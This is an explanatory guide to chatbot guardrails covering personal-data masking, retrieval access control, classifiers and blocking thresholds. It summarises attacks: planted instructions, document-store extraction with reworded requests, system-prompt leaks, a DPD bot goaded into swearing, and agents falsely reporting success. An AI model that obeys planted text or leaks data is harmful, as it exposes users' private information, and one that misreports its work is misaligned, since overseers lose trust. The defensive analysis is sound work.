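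Several methods may find the same name, so the program has to merge the matches. Yashwant and colleagues sort them by starting position, with the longer first when two start at the same place, and skip any match that overlaps one already accepted. Skipping matches can leave data exposed. Suppose a customer writes "Hank Tate 4521 Maple Ave" and the model wrongly marks "Hank Tate 4521" as a name. The program then skips the address match because both include "4521", and "Maple Ave" stays in the text. Masking everything covered by either match would be safer.

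Finally, the program replaces each value with a numbered placeholder, such as PERSON_1 or PHONE_NUMBER_1, and reuses it whenever the value recurs. The model can then tell two people apart, which it couldn't do if every name became "REDACTED". But in this design, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes PERSON_1 and "Andre" alone becomes PERSON_2, so the model may treat the same man as two people.

### A comparison of four designs

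In November 2026, Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs for removing personal data from resumes. All four searched for patterns and for the resume owner's name, and three also used spaCy. The test set was 100 synthetic resumes with 900 personal values to remove and 600 business terms, such as skills and employers, to keep.

| Design | Personal values caught | Median time per resume |
|---|---|---|
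| Patterns | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio, using spaCy | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| spaCy's name finder alone, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms |

Every design kept all 600 business terms. The last design is the fastest of those that caught everything, and its 13 milliseconds is negligible next to the roughly nine seconds a language-model call took in the comparison workload.

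The 88.9% detection rate mostly reflects how the resumes were built. Each has nine personal values, including the name of a reference who can vouch for the applicant. Patterns missed that name every time and caught the other eight values, and 8/9 is 88.9%. Adding a second reference's name and phone number to each resume would have lowered the rate to 9/11, or 81.8%.

The 100% figure is just as specific to this test. The generator took the references' names from a list of only five, so the whole advantage over patterns alone came from recognising those five names. All the resumes had the same layout, and the list of words to ignore suited their vocabulary. Yashwant and colleagues say that the figure applies only to these resumes and expect misses on messy real text. Customers misspell names, leave out capital letters and mention relatives by nickname. The experiment does show that patterns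 alone can't find an unknown person's name, and that a name finder adds almost no processing time.

### Redacting text that people wrote

Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) set a much harder task in *RedacBench*. They took 514 human-written texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and wrote 187 policies about what to keep confidential. They broke the texts into 8,053 facts, including facts that a reader could infer, and marked which ones each policy protected. After a language model redacted a text, another model judged which facts a reader could still work out.

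The redacting models either deleted sensitive words or rewrote the text once or twice to remove sensitive content. Here are the results for three of the eleven models, as the percentage of sensitive facts removed followed by the percentage of harmless facts kept:

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 38.9 / 80.2 | 41.8 / 75.8 | 44.6 / 78.3 |
| One rewrite | 72.3 / 48.7 | 63.4 / 57.2 | 59.5 / 68.6 |
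| Two rewrites | 77.1 / 45.6 | 80.9 / 37.6 | 68.5 / 55.8 |

Across all the models, deleting words removed only 36–52% of the sensitive facts. The highest removal rate was 80.9%, but nearly two-thirds of the harmless facts were lost too. If a program deleted facts at random, the percentage of sensitive facts removed and the percentage of harmless facts kept would add up to about 100, because it would remove both kinds at the same rate. The published pairs add up to between 116 and 128. More aggressive rewriting therefore removed more sensitive facts mostly by removing more facts of every kind.

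These results don't contradict the 100% on resumes, since removing phone numbers is much easier than removing every hint of a business plan. Jeon and colleagues didn't test Presidio, and their models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But a company that wants to protect "all confidential information" faces a task more like RedacBench than the resume test, and a masking tool is unlikely to be enough.

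### Identifying someone without an identifier

Masking a name often leaves enough information to identify the person, because details that may be harmless alone, such as city, employer and job title, can together single someone out. In the resume study's example, the masked text still says that the applicant's reference, PERSON_3, is a shift supervisor, and it names the applicant's employer. If PERSON_3 works there too, a colleague could easily guess who it is.

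Totals and averages can also reveal personal data. If an employee asks an internal chatbot for the average pay of pastry chefs and there is only one pastry chef, the average is that person's salary. A program can refuse to report averages for small groups, but no similar rule covers ordinary phrases such as "the chef who was off sick in March".

A user can also supply the masked name in the question. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) gives the example of a police database whose policy hides the names of minor offenders. A user who knows that the database contains only one John Doe asks what offence he committed. The system finds his record, masks the name and answers that a man didn't pay for his parking spot, so the user still learns what John Doe did. The only reliable protection is not to retrieve records that the user isn't allowed to read.

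### Why access rights belong in the search

Suppose a pizza shop's chatbot drafts the reply "The number is 555-123-4567", giving the phone number of a customer named Hank. This is fine if Hank is asking which number the shop has on file, and probably also if a driver needs it to deliver his pizza. It is a leak if another customer is asking. A filter that checks only the reply can detect the phone number but can't determine whether the person asking is allowed to see it.

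The lesson on personal data acknowledges that access should depend on the user's authorisation, but its remedy is to filter personal data from replies. A filter that masks every phone number would hide the shop's own number from customers who want to call. It would also let through a confidential statement such as "We're closing the Harbour Street branch in March", which contains no personal data. A developer could give the filter the user's access rights, but it would also need the source document for each statement, which the search already has.

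The developer should therefore store with each passage a list of the groups that may read it. When a customer asks a question, the system gets their groups from the login and searches only the passages open to those groups. This restriction has to apply before the search picks its top *k* passages. If the search picks the five best passages first and all five come from the staff rota, removing them leaves the model with no passages, even if a public page with the answer ranks sixth.

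The access lists also have to stay current. If the index copies a document's permissions once a month, someone who changes jobs could keep reading files from their old job for weeks. A summary of several documents should be open only to people who are allowed to read all of them.

Access lists work poorly when one document mixes public and private content, such as a medical record that a researcher may read only with the patient's name removed. Al Masoud and colleagues tested two ways of handling such documents. In the first, they put the privacy rules in the same prompt as the question and the full text. In the second, a separate model call redacted the text, by rewriting it or masking the sensitive parts, before the answering call received it.

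| Method | Privacy score | Completeness score | Privacy score with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the answering prompt | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Rewriting the text first | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Masking the text first | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The privacy score is the share of the relevant rules that the answer obeyed. With the rules in the prompt, about half were broken even without an attack. Masking the data first made the answers somewhat less complete but far more private. It also protected the data much better against a planted instruction, because the answering model never received what was masked.

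The scores come from two small open models and 20 synthetic articles, so stronger models might follow the rules better. The test also checked for particular sensitive words, so it would miss a paraphrased leak. The ordering is still convincing, because a model can't repeat something it never received. Al Masoud and colleagues recommend never combining unfiltered data with an untrusted person's unfiltered text in a prompt if the output goes to that person.

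### Stopping people from copying the document store

Someone who asks enough questions may be able to collect much of a knowledge base. This hardly matters for the pizzeria's public menu, but it would for patient records or a database that a company sells access to.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, try to recognise such attempts from the search results. They assume that an ordinary question matches several passages about equally well, while a question aimed at private data matches one record much better than the rest. Their program turns the top *k* similarity scores into proportions *p*₁ to *p*ₖ that add up to 1, then measures how evenly they are spread:

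*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

*H* is 1 when all the passages match equally well and falls towards 0 when one dominates. The program also calculates the margin *M*, the gap between the two best scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It blocks the question if

α(1 − *H*) + β*M* ≥ τ,

where α and β set the weight of each part and τ is the threshold.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on patient–doctor conversations with four known extraction methods and three language models. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of hostile questions that still obtained at least one piece of personal data:

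| Defence | Hostile questions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Rewording the question | 35–100% |
| Summarising the passages | 40–87% |
| Rule-based filter | 3–55% |
| Checking shortened versions of the question | 3–68% |
| RAG-CT | 0–8% |

RAG-CT could have a serious problem with blocking ordinary questions, but the paper doesn't report how many it blocks. "Do you take cards?" may match one sentence in a pizzeria's documents far better than any other, just as a question aimed at one patient's record would. A bot for looking up individual orders would produce such matches constantly.

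A language model can also screen questions by their wording. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text an attacker could collect with 200 questions, as a share of the most that the search could have returned. On a set of financial documents, six existing attack methods collected between 7% and 58% without a defence. When GPT-4.1-mini screened the questions, none collected more than 2%.

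The protection was much weaker against requests reworded to look harmless, which obtained up to 60%. Adding a check that blocked replies too similar to the retrieved text cut the maximum to 30%. A good result against known methods is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail will stop new ones, and it makes sense to also limit how many questions one account can ask.

Zhang and colleagues also found that systems whose answers stayed closer to the retrieved passages tended to leak more. Summarising the passages first reduced leakage but made the answers less faithful to the documents. This tradeoff is another reason to control what the search can return.

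### Private text and system prompts in replies

A check on the draft reply is a useful second layer even with access control. The shop can make an exact list of staff members' private numbers and search each reply for them, while exempting its own public number.

Checks that measure overlap can catch wholesale copying but are less suitable for small leaks. The reply check in Zhang and colleagues' experiment used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and blocked replies scoring above 0.5. Suppose the retrieved text has 300 words and the reply consists of ten words copied from it, including a phone number. The match covers 100% of the reply but only 3.3% of the source, so the score combining these two proportions is 2 × 1 × 0.033 / (1 + 0.033) ≈ 0.06, and the reply passes.

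A system prompt can leak in the same way as a document, because both are part of the same input. A developer can put a random string in the prompt and block any reply that contains it, or block replies that share a long run of words with the prompt. Both checks are easy to program but miss paraphrases and translations. An LLM judge may catch those, although the one in Peng and colleagues' example missed a revealed instruction.

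It is therefore safest to write the prompt as if customers will read it. The pizzeria's seven instructions would cause little harm if published. A leaked staff discount code or ordering system password would cause more, so neither belongs in the prompt. The program that applies the discount can hold the code instead.

### Leaks through written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can contain data that the final reply leaves out. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) gave six models eleven kinds of invented personal data and a policy against repeating it, then asked for the data. The models repeated it in 52.3% of tests when asked directly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. For US Social Security numbers, Llama 3.3's rate rose from 4% to 100%.

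The step-by-step prompt also asked the model to recall the earlier conversation, so reasoning may not account for the whole increase. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Repeating a user's own phone number back to them reveals nothing new to them, so the danger is mainly that the reasoning goes into logs that other people can read, or that the data came from a document rather than the user.

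Ahrend and colleagues then tested filters on the output. The risk-weighted score averages F1 scores, with card and social security numbers counting nine times as much as names.

| Filter | Recall | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Trained classifier | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Named-entity model (GLiNER2) | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 0.85 | 0.74 |

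Claude Opus caught the most leaks overall, but GLiNER2 did better on the most sensitive numbers. No filter was best for every model. Opus had a risk-weighted score above 0.99 on output from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.26 on output from DeepSeek-R1. The rule-based filter used very crude rules (one treated a hyphen as a sign of a social security number), so its low score isn't a fair measure of well-written rules.

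Masking the input avoids much of this problem, because a model that receives only PHONE_NUMBER_1 can't write the real number in its reasoning. If the model needs the real data, the company should give the model's reasoning the same protection as the original document and keep it out of ordinary logs.

### One customer's data in another customer's session

One user's data can also reach another without any mistake by the model. To save money, a developer might store replies and reuse them when someone asks the same question. This is fine for "When do you close?", but if Hank asks "Where is my order?" and the bot stores "Two Margheritas, on their way to 4521 Maple Ave", the next customer to ask could receive Hank's address. A filter might well have allowed that reply, since it was correct for Hank.

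The storage system must record an owner for every saved conversation, cached reply and remembered preference, and the program must check that this owner matches the logged-in account before returning the item. Only replies built entirely from public documents should go into a shared cache.

The website around a chatbot can also leak data. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reports a flaw in ChatGPT's web version that could expose a user's private chats after the user opened a shared link. Security researchers tested the flaw only on their own accounts, and OpenAI fixed it on October 26, 2026, eight days after they reported it. No check on messages or replies would have stopped such a leak, because the data didn't pass through the model.

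A company can test for leaks between accounts much as Moore tested the providers, by putting a unique made-up phrase in one test account and looking for it in replies to another. The test should include many simultaneous conversations, because some faults appear only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment.

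## Harmful, offensive and commercially damaging replies

A reply can harm the customer who reads it, other people, or the company that runs the chatbot. Customers can be harmed by dangerous advice or by a careless response when they are in crisis. Abuse and discriminatory remarks harm the people they target. Insults to the company and praise for a rival mostly hurt the company's business and reputation.

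The most serious reported cases involve the deaths of users. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI companions, was sued over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). These lawsuits are allegations and don't by themselves establish what caused the deaths.

The delivery company DPD suffered only embarrassment. In January 2024 its bot failed to connect Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician looking for a parcel, with a human representative. Beauchamp then got it to write a poem about its uselessness (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). The bot said it wasn't allowed to swear, but swore when Beauchamp asked it to. When he asked for the names of better delivery firms, it described DPD as slow and unreliable (HRD, *AI chatbot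 calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'*). DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the bot.

In Rajpal's course, a customer planning a large order asks the pizzeria's bot to compare Alfredo's Pizza Cafe with a nearby rival, Pizza by Alfredo. The system prompt forbids discussing other pizza chains, but the bot lists reasons to choose each one. None of these reasons comes from the shop's documents, so some may also be false.

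### How a fixed-category classifier works

A fixed-category safety classifier is a model trained to recognise a set list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, has 14 categories, including hate, self-harm, violent crimes, defamation and "specialized advice" (Meta, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*).

The program gives the classifier the category list and the conversation, and specifies whether to judge the user's message or the bot's reply. The classifier returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories involved, such as S10 for hate. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes using the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a score, which the program compares with a threshold.

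Many chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a check on the finished text may come after the customer has read the harmful part. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a classifier that produces a new score after every token and stops the reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold can catch a harmful one-word reply, and the lower one catches a reply that turns harmful gradually.

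### What a general list leaves out

None of Meta's categories clearly covers the DPD bot's swearing or the comparison of two pizzerias. Hoover and colleagues make the same point about Air Canada, since offering a refund is harmful only if the company doesn't allow it. When they added a "Policy Violations" category to Llama Guard 3, defined by the operator's own rules, the model's F1 on their test was 13.1%. The test is hard, with some rules broken only over several turns, but a score that low suggests that a guard model built to read custom policies would be a better choice.

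A check for banned content can miss a poor response to someone in crisis, because the failure is in what the reply leaves out. For example, a customer might write, "Cancel my order, I don't want to be alive tonight", and a shop's bot might reply, "No problem, I've cancelled it!" The shop needs a separate rule that if a customer appears to be in danger, the bot must send a message that a person wrote in advance, with local emergency and crisis numbers, and alert a member of staff.

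Classifiers often name the wrong category of harm, so a "self-harm" label alone is not a reliable trigger for that message. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guards named 15 categories of harm, using an average of the F1 scores for each category. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 3.9% and Google's ShieldGemma 9B scored 40.8%. Some of the errors arose because the guards had learned different categories from those in the test. Training on the new categories raised both scores to about 69%, but the retrained guards scored only 28.9% and 24.5% on conversations from sources left out of the training.

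### How well current classifiers do

In November 2026, Lenin and colleagues compared average F1 scores on six sets of English replies. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Parameters (billions) | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 81.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 70.5 |
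| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 68.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 65.6 |

HaloGuard's small size is more impressive than its narrow lead, because its thresholds were chosen on these same tests. When the thresholds were chosen on one half of each test and scored on the other half, its average was 83.3%, slightly below Qwen3Guard's. Part of the training was also designed around mistakes on the six tests, though it did not include the test items themselves.

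Meta's models score low largely because they miss harmful replies. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% of harmful replies, compared with 82.4% for Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B in its stricter setting.

The same classifier can miss harmful content on one test and flag safe content on another. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2% of harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Its false alarm rate was lower than the 32.9% average for the general-purpose models. The published scores from the test by Mo and colleagues imply that ShieldGemma 9B flagged about 80% of the safe conversations. The two teams may have given it different categories or instructions, so a shop should test a classifier with the exact prompt it plans to use.

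A classifier can also judge a reply mostly by the request that came before it. Lenin and colleagues tested their first version on pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one harmful, and it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. In its training data, 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the request alone was usually enough to predict whether the reply was harmful. Such a classifier could block the pizzeria bot's polite refusal to tell a racist joke.

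The researchers then trained a copy of the model on pairs that differed only in the reply, and averaged its parameters with the original's. False alarms across the six tests fell from 1,465 to 912, but the averaged model still missed 30.1% of the harmful replies on one test.

### Offensive words and innocent ones

A list of swear words would have caught the DPD bot's swearing. But such lists often flag innocent text, as do trained classifiers. Lenin and colleagues give the examples of "coke" meaning the drink and "kill the lights". A list that matches parts of words could also flag a pizza puttanesca, because the name contains "puttane", the plural of an Italian insult. Matching whole words would prevent this, and running the entire menu through the check before launch would reveal any other innocent matches.

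Checking the customer's language is riskier than checking the bot's. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* (Hogg, 2025) describes a customer who asked the bank's bot about merging two accounts. The bot replied, "Please don’t use words like that", apparently mistaking the bank's name for an insult. Virgin Money said the cause was more complicated than one banned word, and the bot was an older one without a generative model. Even a correct match would be a poor reason to end a conversation, because a customer who swears about a cold pizza still needs help. A pizza shop should therefore apply its swearing rule only to the bot's replies.

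Word lists do little against discrimination because it can be expressed without offensive words. In Hu's tests, the general-purpose model OLMo-2-7B did not flag the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools," while Gemma-2-9B did. On another item, Llama-3.1-8B flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents.

Detecting insults to the company also requires judging what a reply means. An LLM judge could apply the rule "The reply must not insult the company, its staff or its products." It needs an exception for honest apologies, or the judge may block "Sorry, we delivered your pizza an hour late."

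### Checking for competitors' names

The lesson *Preventing competitor mentions* builds a two-stage check. The program first searches the reply for each competitor's exact name, ignoring capitalization, and fails the reply if it finds one. If it finds none, it tries to catch alternative names, such as "JPMC" for JPMorgan. A named-entity model picks out all the names in the reply, an embedding model turns each into a vector, and the program fails the reply if any vector is close enough to a competitor's.

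Misspellings and indirect references need further tests:

| Bot's words | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| "Pizza by Alfredo" | Exact match |
| "Pizza by Alfrdo" | Count the letters that differ from the listed name |
| "PBA" | A list of known short names, or vector similarity |
| "The place across the road is cheaper" | An LLM judge |

The last example contains no name, so entity recognition would find nothing to compare. A judge could apply the rule "The reply must not recommend another restaurant or compare the shop with one, whether or not it gives a name."

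These tests should run on the bot's reply, not the customer's message. A customer may reasonably ask "Do you match Pizza by Alfredo's prices?", and the bot can answer by describing the shop's own offers. The message that replaces a blocked reply must also leave out the rival's name, because "I can't discuss Pizza by Alfredo" would fail the same check.

### Two pizzerias called Alfredo

In the lesson, the finished check correctly blocks a reply that names the rival shop, Pizza by Alfredo. A reply that names only the bot's own shop, Alfredo's Pizza Cafe, is a harder test. The two names share the words "pizza" and "Alfredo", so their vectors are probably close. A threshold loose enough to match "JPMC" with JPMorgan might also match the shop's name with its rival's, and the check would then block replies that name the shop.

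The program can avoid this by setting aside the shop's own name, and any approved short form, before it looks for competitors. It can then compare each remaining name with both businesses and flag only those closer to the rival. Some replies would still cause trouble, as these invented ones show:

| Reply | Exact match | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Pizza by Alfredo is cheaper for groups." | Flags it | Block |
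| "Alfredo's is cheaper for groups." | Passes it | Depends which shop the conversation was about |
| "Try the new pizza by Alfredo, our head chef." | Flags it | Allow |
| "You ordered from Pizza by Alfredo, which is a different business." | Flags it | Allow |

Checking capital letters would save the head chef's pizza, but it would miss a rival's name typed in lower case.

The mistaken order matters more. With names this similar, some customers will contact the wrong shop about a late delivery or check the wrong menu for allergens, and the bot needs to be able to tell them. A total ban on the rival's name would make that harder, so the rule should forbid comparisons and recommendations but let the bot clear up a mix-up. The name search can then be a first filter, and an LLM judge can read the whole conversation whenever the search finds a match or an ambiguous "Alfredo's".

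### When a block is worse than a refusal

Blocking a message has a drawback even when the message is dangerous. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as covert poisoning and overdose, and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam collection. Each guard either blocked the question with a standard refusal or passed it to a chatbot.

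In the study's detailed results, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of the harmless ones, respectively. The main results table gives 7.4% and 5.3% for wrongly blocked questions. It also says ShieldGemma blocked 1,044 of 1,100 questions, which is 94.9%, not the 98.5% printed beside it. ShieldGemma's advantage is therefore uncertain. OpenAI's moderation service wrongly blocked almost no harmless questions but caught only 46% of the dangerous ones.

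Li and colleagues also had a language model score the replies to the dangerous questions for "safe helpfulness". A reply scores well if it withholds the dangerous details and still offers sound guidance, such as where to get medical help. The table shows the effect of adding Llama Guard to three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Unsafe replies, alone | Unsafe replies, with guard | Safe helpfulness, alone | Safe helpfulness, with guard |
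|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 0.1% | 96.2% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0.1% | 81.3% | 1.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.9% | 0.1% | 65.3% | 1.3% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the guard prevented about 16 unsafe replies but replaced more than a thousand thoughtful refusals with a bare refusal. Someone who asks about a lethal dose while thinking of suicide may be much better off with the chatbot's own refusal, which can urge them to get help. For Mistral-7B, the guard prevented over 400 unsafe replies, which is probably worth losing the chatbot's own refusals.

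The fall in helpfulness also depends on what the block message says. The standard refusal contained no guidance, so it earned no points for helpfulness. A message with emergency and crisis numbers might have done much better, but the study didn't test one. A company whose chatbot already refuses well could let it answer, check the reply instead of the question, and replace any reply that fails with a carefully written message.

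### Whether to ban professional advice

Many companies would like to forbid medical, legal and financial advice altogether. Such a ban is fairly easy to check, because two people reading a reply will usually agree on whether it recommends a medicine. It also doesn't depend on the customer's honesty, whereas a rule that allowed nurses to ask about overdoses would also allow anyone who claimed to be a nurse. About 40% of the dangerous questions in the medical study had a professional or forensic framing, such as a request for help with a toxicology report.

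The objection to a ban is that it withholds information people legitimately need. The harmless questions that Llama Guard blocked included one about easing breathing distress in palliative care. Lenin and colleagues note that harmful and harmless replies on such subjects use many of the same words but differ in how specific and usable the instructions are. Hoover and colleagues add that a medical service may want to block sexual content but still has to discuss anatomy.

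Li and colleagues favour finer judgements that consider the purpose of the question, the dosage and the patient's circumstances. A check often can't confirm these details from the conversation. Leaving the judgement to the chatbot works well with some models and very badly with others. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe content in reply to 0.2% of the dangerous questions, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5.5 and 61.8% for OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model.

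A rule can avoid some of this difficulty by depending on what the reply does instead of who is asking:

| Customer's question | Under a complete ban | Under a rule about the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the pesto contain nuts?" | Possibly blocked as medical | Answer from the allergen table |
| "Milk makes me ill. Is one slice safe?" | Blocked | Say which ingredients contain milk, but don't judge the risk |
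| "How much antihistamine should I take?" | Blocked | Decline, and suggest a pharmacist or, for a severe reaction, emergency services |

This rule is harder to test than a ban, because the reply to the second question has to answer part of it and refuse the rest. The developer has to write examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies to the same question and check that the judge can tell them apart. A hospital could also take each user's role from the login, as the pizzeria does for refunds. The pizzeria probably needs only a ban with one exception for the allergen table, since it has no reason to give any other medical information.

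## What a set of guardrails catches, wrongly blocks and costs

A shop that adopted every check described so far would run a dozen or more on each exchange. Most published tests run one check at a time, often on a set where a third or half of the items are bad. A live chatbot runs its checks together, and nearly all of its replies are fine, so wrong blocks matter more in live use than in those tests.

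### Why most flags can be wrong when failures are rare

The language-model judge that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+ had a precision of 0.601 and a recall of 0.821. Its false-positive rate follows from the make-up of the set, which has 1,123 unfaithful replies and 2,101 faithful ones:

- Bad replies flagged: 0.821 × 1,123 ≈ 922
- All replies flagged: 922 / 0.601 ≈ 1,534
- Good replies flagged: 1,534 − 922 = 612
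- False-positive rate: 612 / 2,101 ≈ 29%

Now suppose only 2% of a live chatbot's replies contain an unsupported statement. Of 10,000 replies, 200 are bad and 9,800 are good. At the same error rates, the judge flags about 164 of the bad replies and about 2,850 of the good ones, so only about 5% of its flags are right. In general, if π is the share of bad replies, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate,

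precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 29% to about 1.7%, with no loss of recall, for half of the flags to be correct.

This calculation illustrates the arithmetic and does not forecast any deployment. The 2% is an assumption, and Chen and colleagues selected hard cases, so a judge may do much better on ordinary replies. Case selection made a large difference in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), where one detector's precision at a 2% attack rate was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult.

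The same problem affects programs that look for faulty references in scientific papers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested several of them. The last column applies the formula above to their results:

| Verifier | Faulty references caught | Good references flagged | Flags that would be right if 2% were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
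| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Rule-based program, then GPT-5.1 if unsure | 97.4% | 3.9% | 34% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro misses more than half of the faulty references, but its flags would be right four times as often as GPT-5.1's. Database lookups helped GPT-5.1 catch more faulty references, but the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. The last row probably overstates how well the rule-based program performs, because the researchers developed it alongside the test.

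### How wrong blocks add up

Several checks that each wrongly block few good replies can together block many. If a shop runs five checks that each wrongly block 2% of good replies, and their errors are independent, a good reply passes all five with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, so 9.6% of good replies are blocked. A customer who should receive five good replies in a conversation would have about a 40% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁵).

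Real checks are not fully independent, so the total could be anywhere from 2%, if all five made their mistakes on the same replies, to 10%, if their mistakes never overlapped. The 2% rate used for each check is near the low end of the range in the medical study, where two guard models wrongly blocked between 1.3% and 7.4% of harmless questions.

For five independent checks to wrongly block only 2% of good replies in total, each could wrongly block only about 0.4%. Running each check only where it applies also helps. For example, a check on allergy statements doesn't need to run on a reply about parking.

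Adding rules to a single check can also cause more wrong blocks. When Pal and colleagues added forbidden requests to Uber's list, the additions caused enough wrong blocks to lower the check's overall accuracy from 95.9% to 94.9%.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Most checks produce a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be before the system acts. Let *p* be the probability that a reply is bad, *M* the cost of missing a bad reply and *B* the cost of blocking a good one. Passing the reply costs *pM* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

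*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*).

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this formula for security alerts. For a pizzeria, the thresholds might be:

| Failure | Cost of a miss, compared with a wrong block | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong allergy information | 99 times | 1% |
| Wrong price | 4 times | 20% |
| Harmless off-topic reply | One quarter | 80% |

*Removable Defects* (2026) therefore calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". If the shop starts supplying school lunches, it should be able to lower its allergy threshold without rebuilding the check.

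The formula works only if *p* is accurate for live replies. Take a check that gives a reply a 90% chance of being bad, after its developer calibrated it on a test set where 35% of replies were bad. The check has raised the odds from 35:65, or 0.54, to 90:10, or 9, which is a factor of about 17. If only 2% of live replies are bad, the starting odds are 0.02. Multiplying by 17 gives 0.34, a probability of about 25%. That is enough to block a possible wrong price but not a harmless off-topic reply. (The calculation assumes that good and bad replies in the test set resemble those in use, which the shop has to confirm.)

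### What to do with an uncertain flag

When a check is unsure, blocking the reply is often a poor choice. Suppose a miss costs the shop $20, a wrong block costs $5, and an employee can review the reply and decide correctly for $1. If *p* is the probability that the reply is bad, passing it costs 20*p* dollars on average and blocking it costs 5(1 − *p*), so review is cheapest when *p* is between 5% and 80%. If each review cost $4, it would never be cheaper than both passing and blocking.

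Masking and regenerating don't require an employee, and they do little harm if the flag was wrong. Masking a number by mistake may slightly inconvenience the customer, and regenerating a good reply adds a second model call and a short wait. For a possible mistake about allergies, it makes more sense to hold the reply and bring in an employee.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human reviewers as becoming less reliable as cases pile up, so a threshold that sends them too many cases can make their decisions worse. The shop therefore has to choose the threshold and the staffing together.

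A program can also estimate which of a guardrail's decisions need a second look. *CorrectGuard* (2026) used a separate model to predict whether each decision was correct. For the guard model Qwen3Guard, about 36% of decisions could skip review if the operator accepted a 10% error rate among them. Few operators could afford to have people review the remaining decisions, which make up nearly two-thirds of the total.

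Reviewers with limited time can catch more failures by reading the most suspicious cases first. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for agents that reported success on tasks they had failed. Reading the 10% of records that a small trained detector ranked most suspicious would have found 72% of these cases. The best language-model judge would have found 13% for the same amount of reading. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

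### The order of checks

When checks run one after another, their delays add up. If three checks take 20, 40 and 300 milliseconds, the customer waits 360 milliseconds, compared with 300 if they run at the same time. Running them in parallel uses more computing power, because the slow check runs even when a fast one has already rejected the reply. Every reply must also wait for the slowest check, so if each of five checks is unusually slow once in 100 calls, independently of the others, about 5% of replies will be late.

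Some steps have to run in order. The shop must mask a phone number before it sends the message to the model provider. But a check for political questions can run while the model drafts its reply, and the system can discard the draft if the message fails the check.

Retries add further delay. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes an older system that ran its personal-data and content checks as separate services. Each call made the user wait longer, and each failure led to another attempt or manual review.

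A check that needs little compute can reduce how often a more demanding one runs. HaluGate, part of the system in *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), first checks whether a question needs fact-checking. If half of questions do, the later steps use about half as much compute. However, questions that the first check wrongly rules out never reach the detector. If the first check recognises 95% of the questions that need fact-checking and the detector catches 80% of the errors in the answers it examines, together they catch about 76% of errors, assuming their mistakes are independent.

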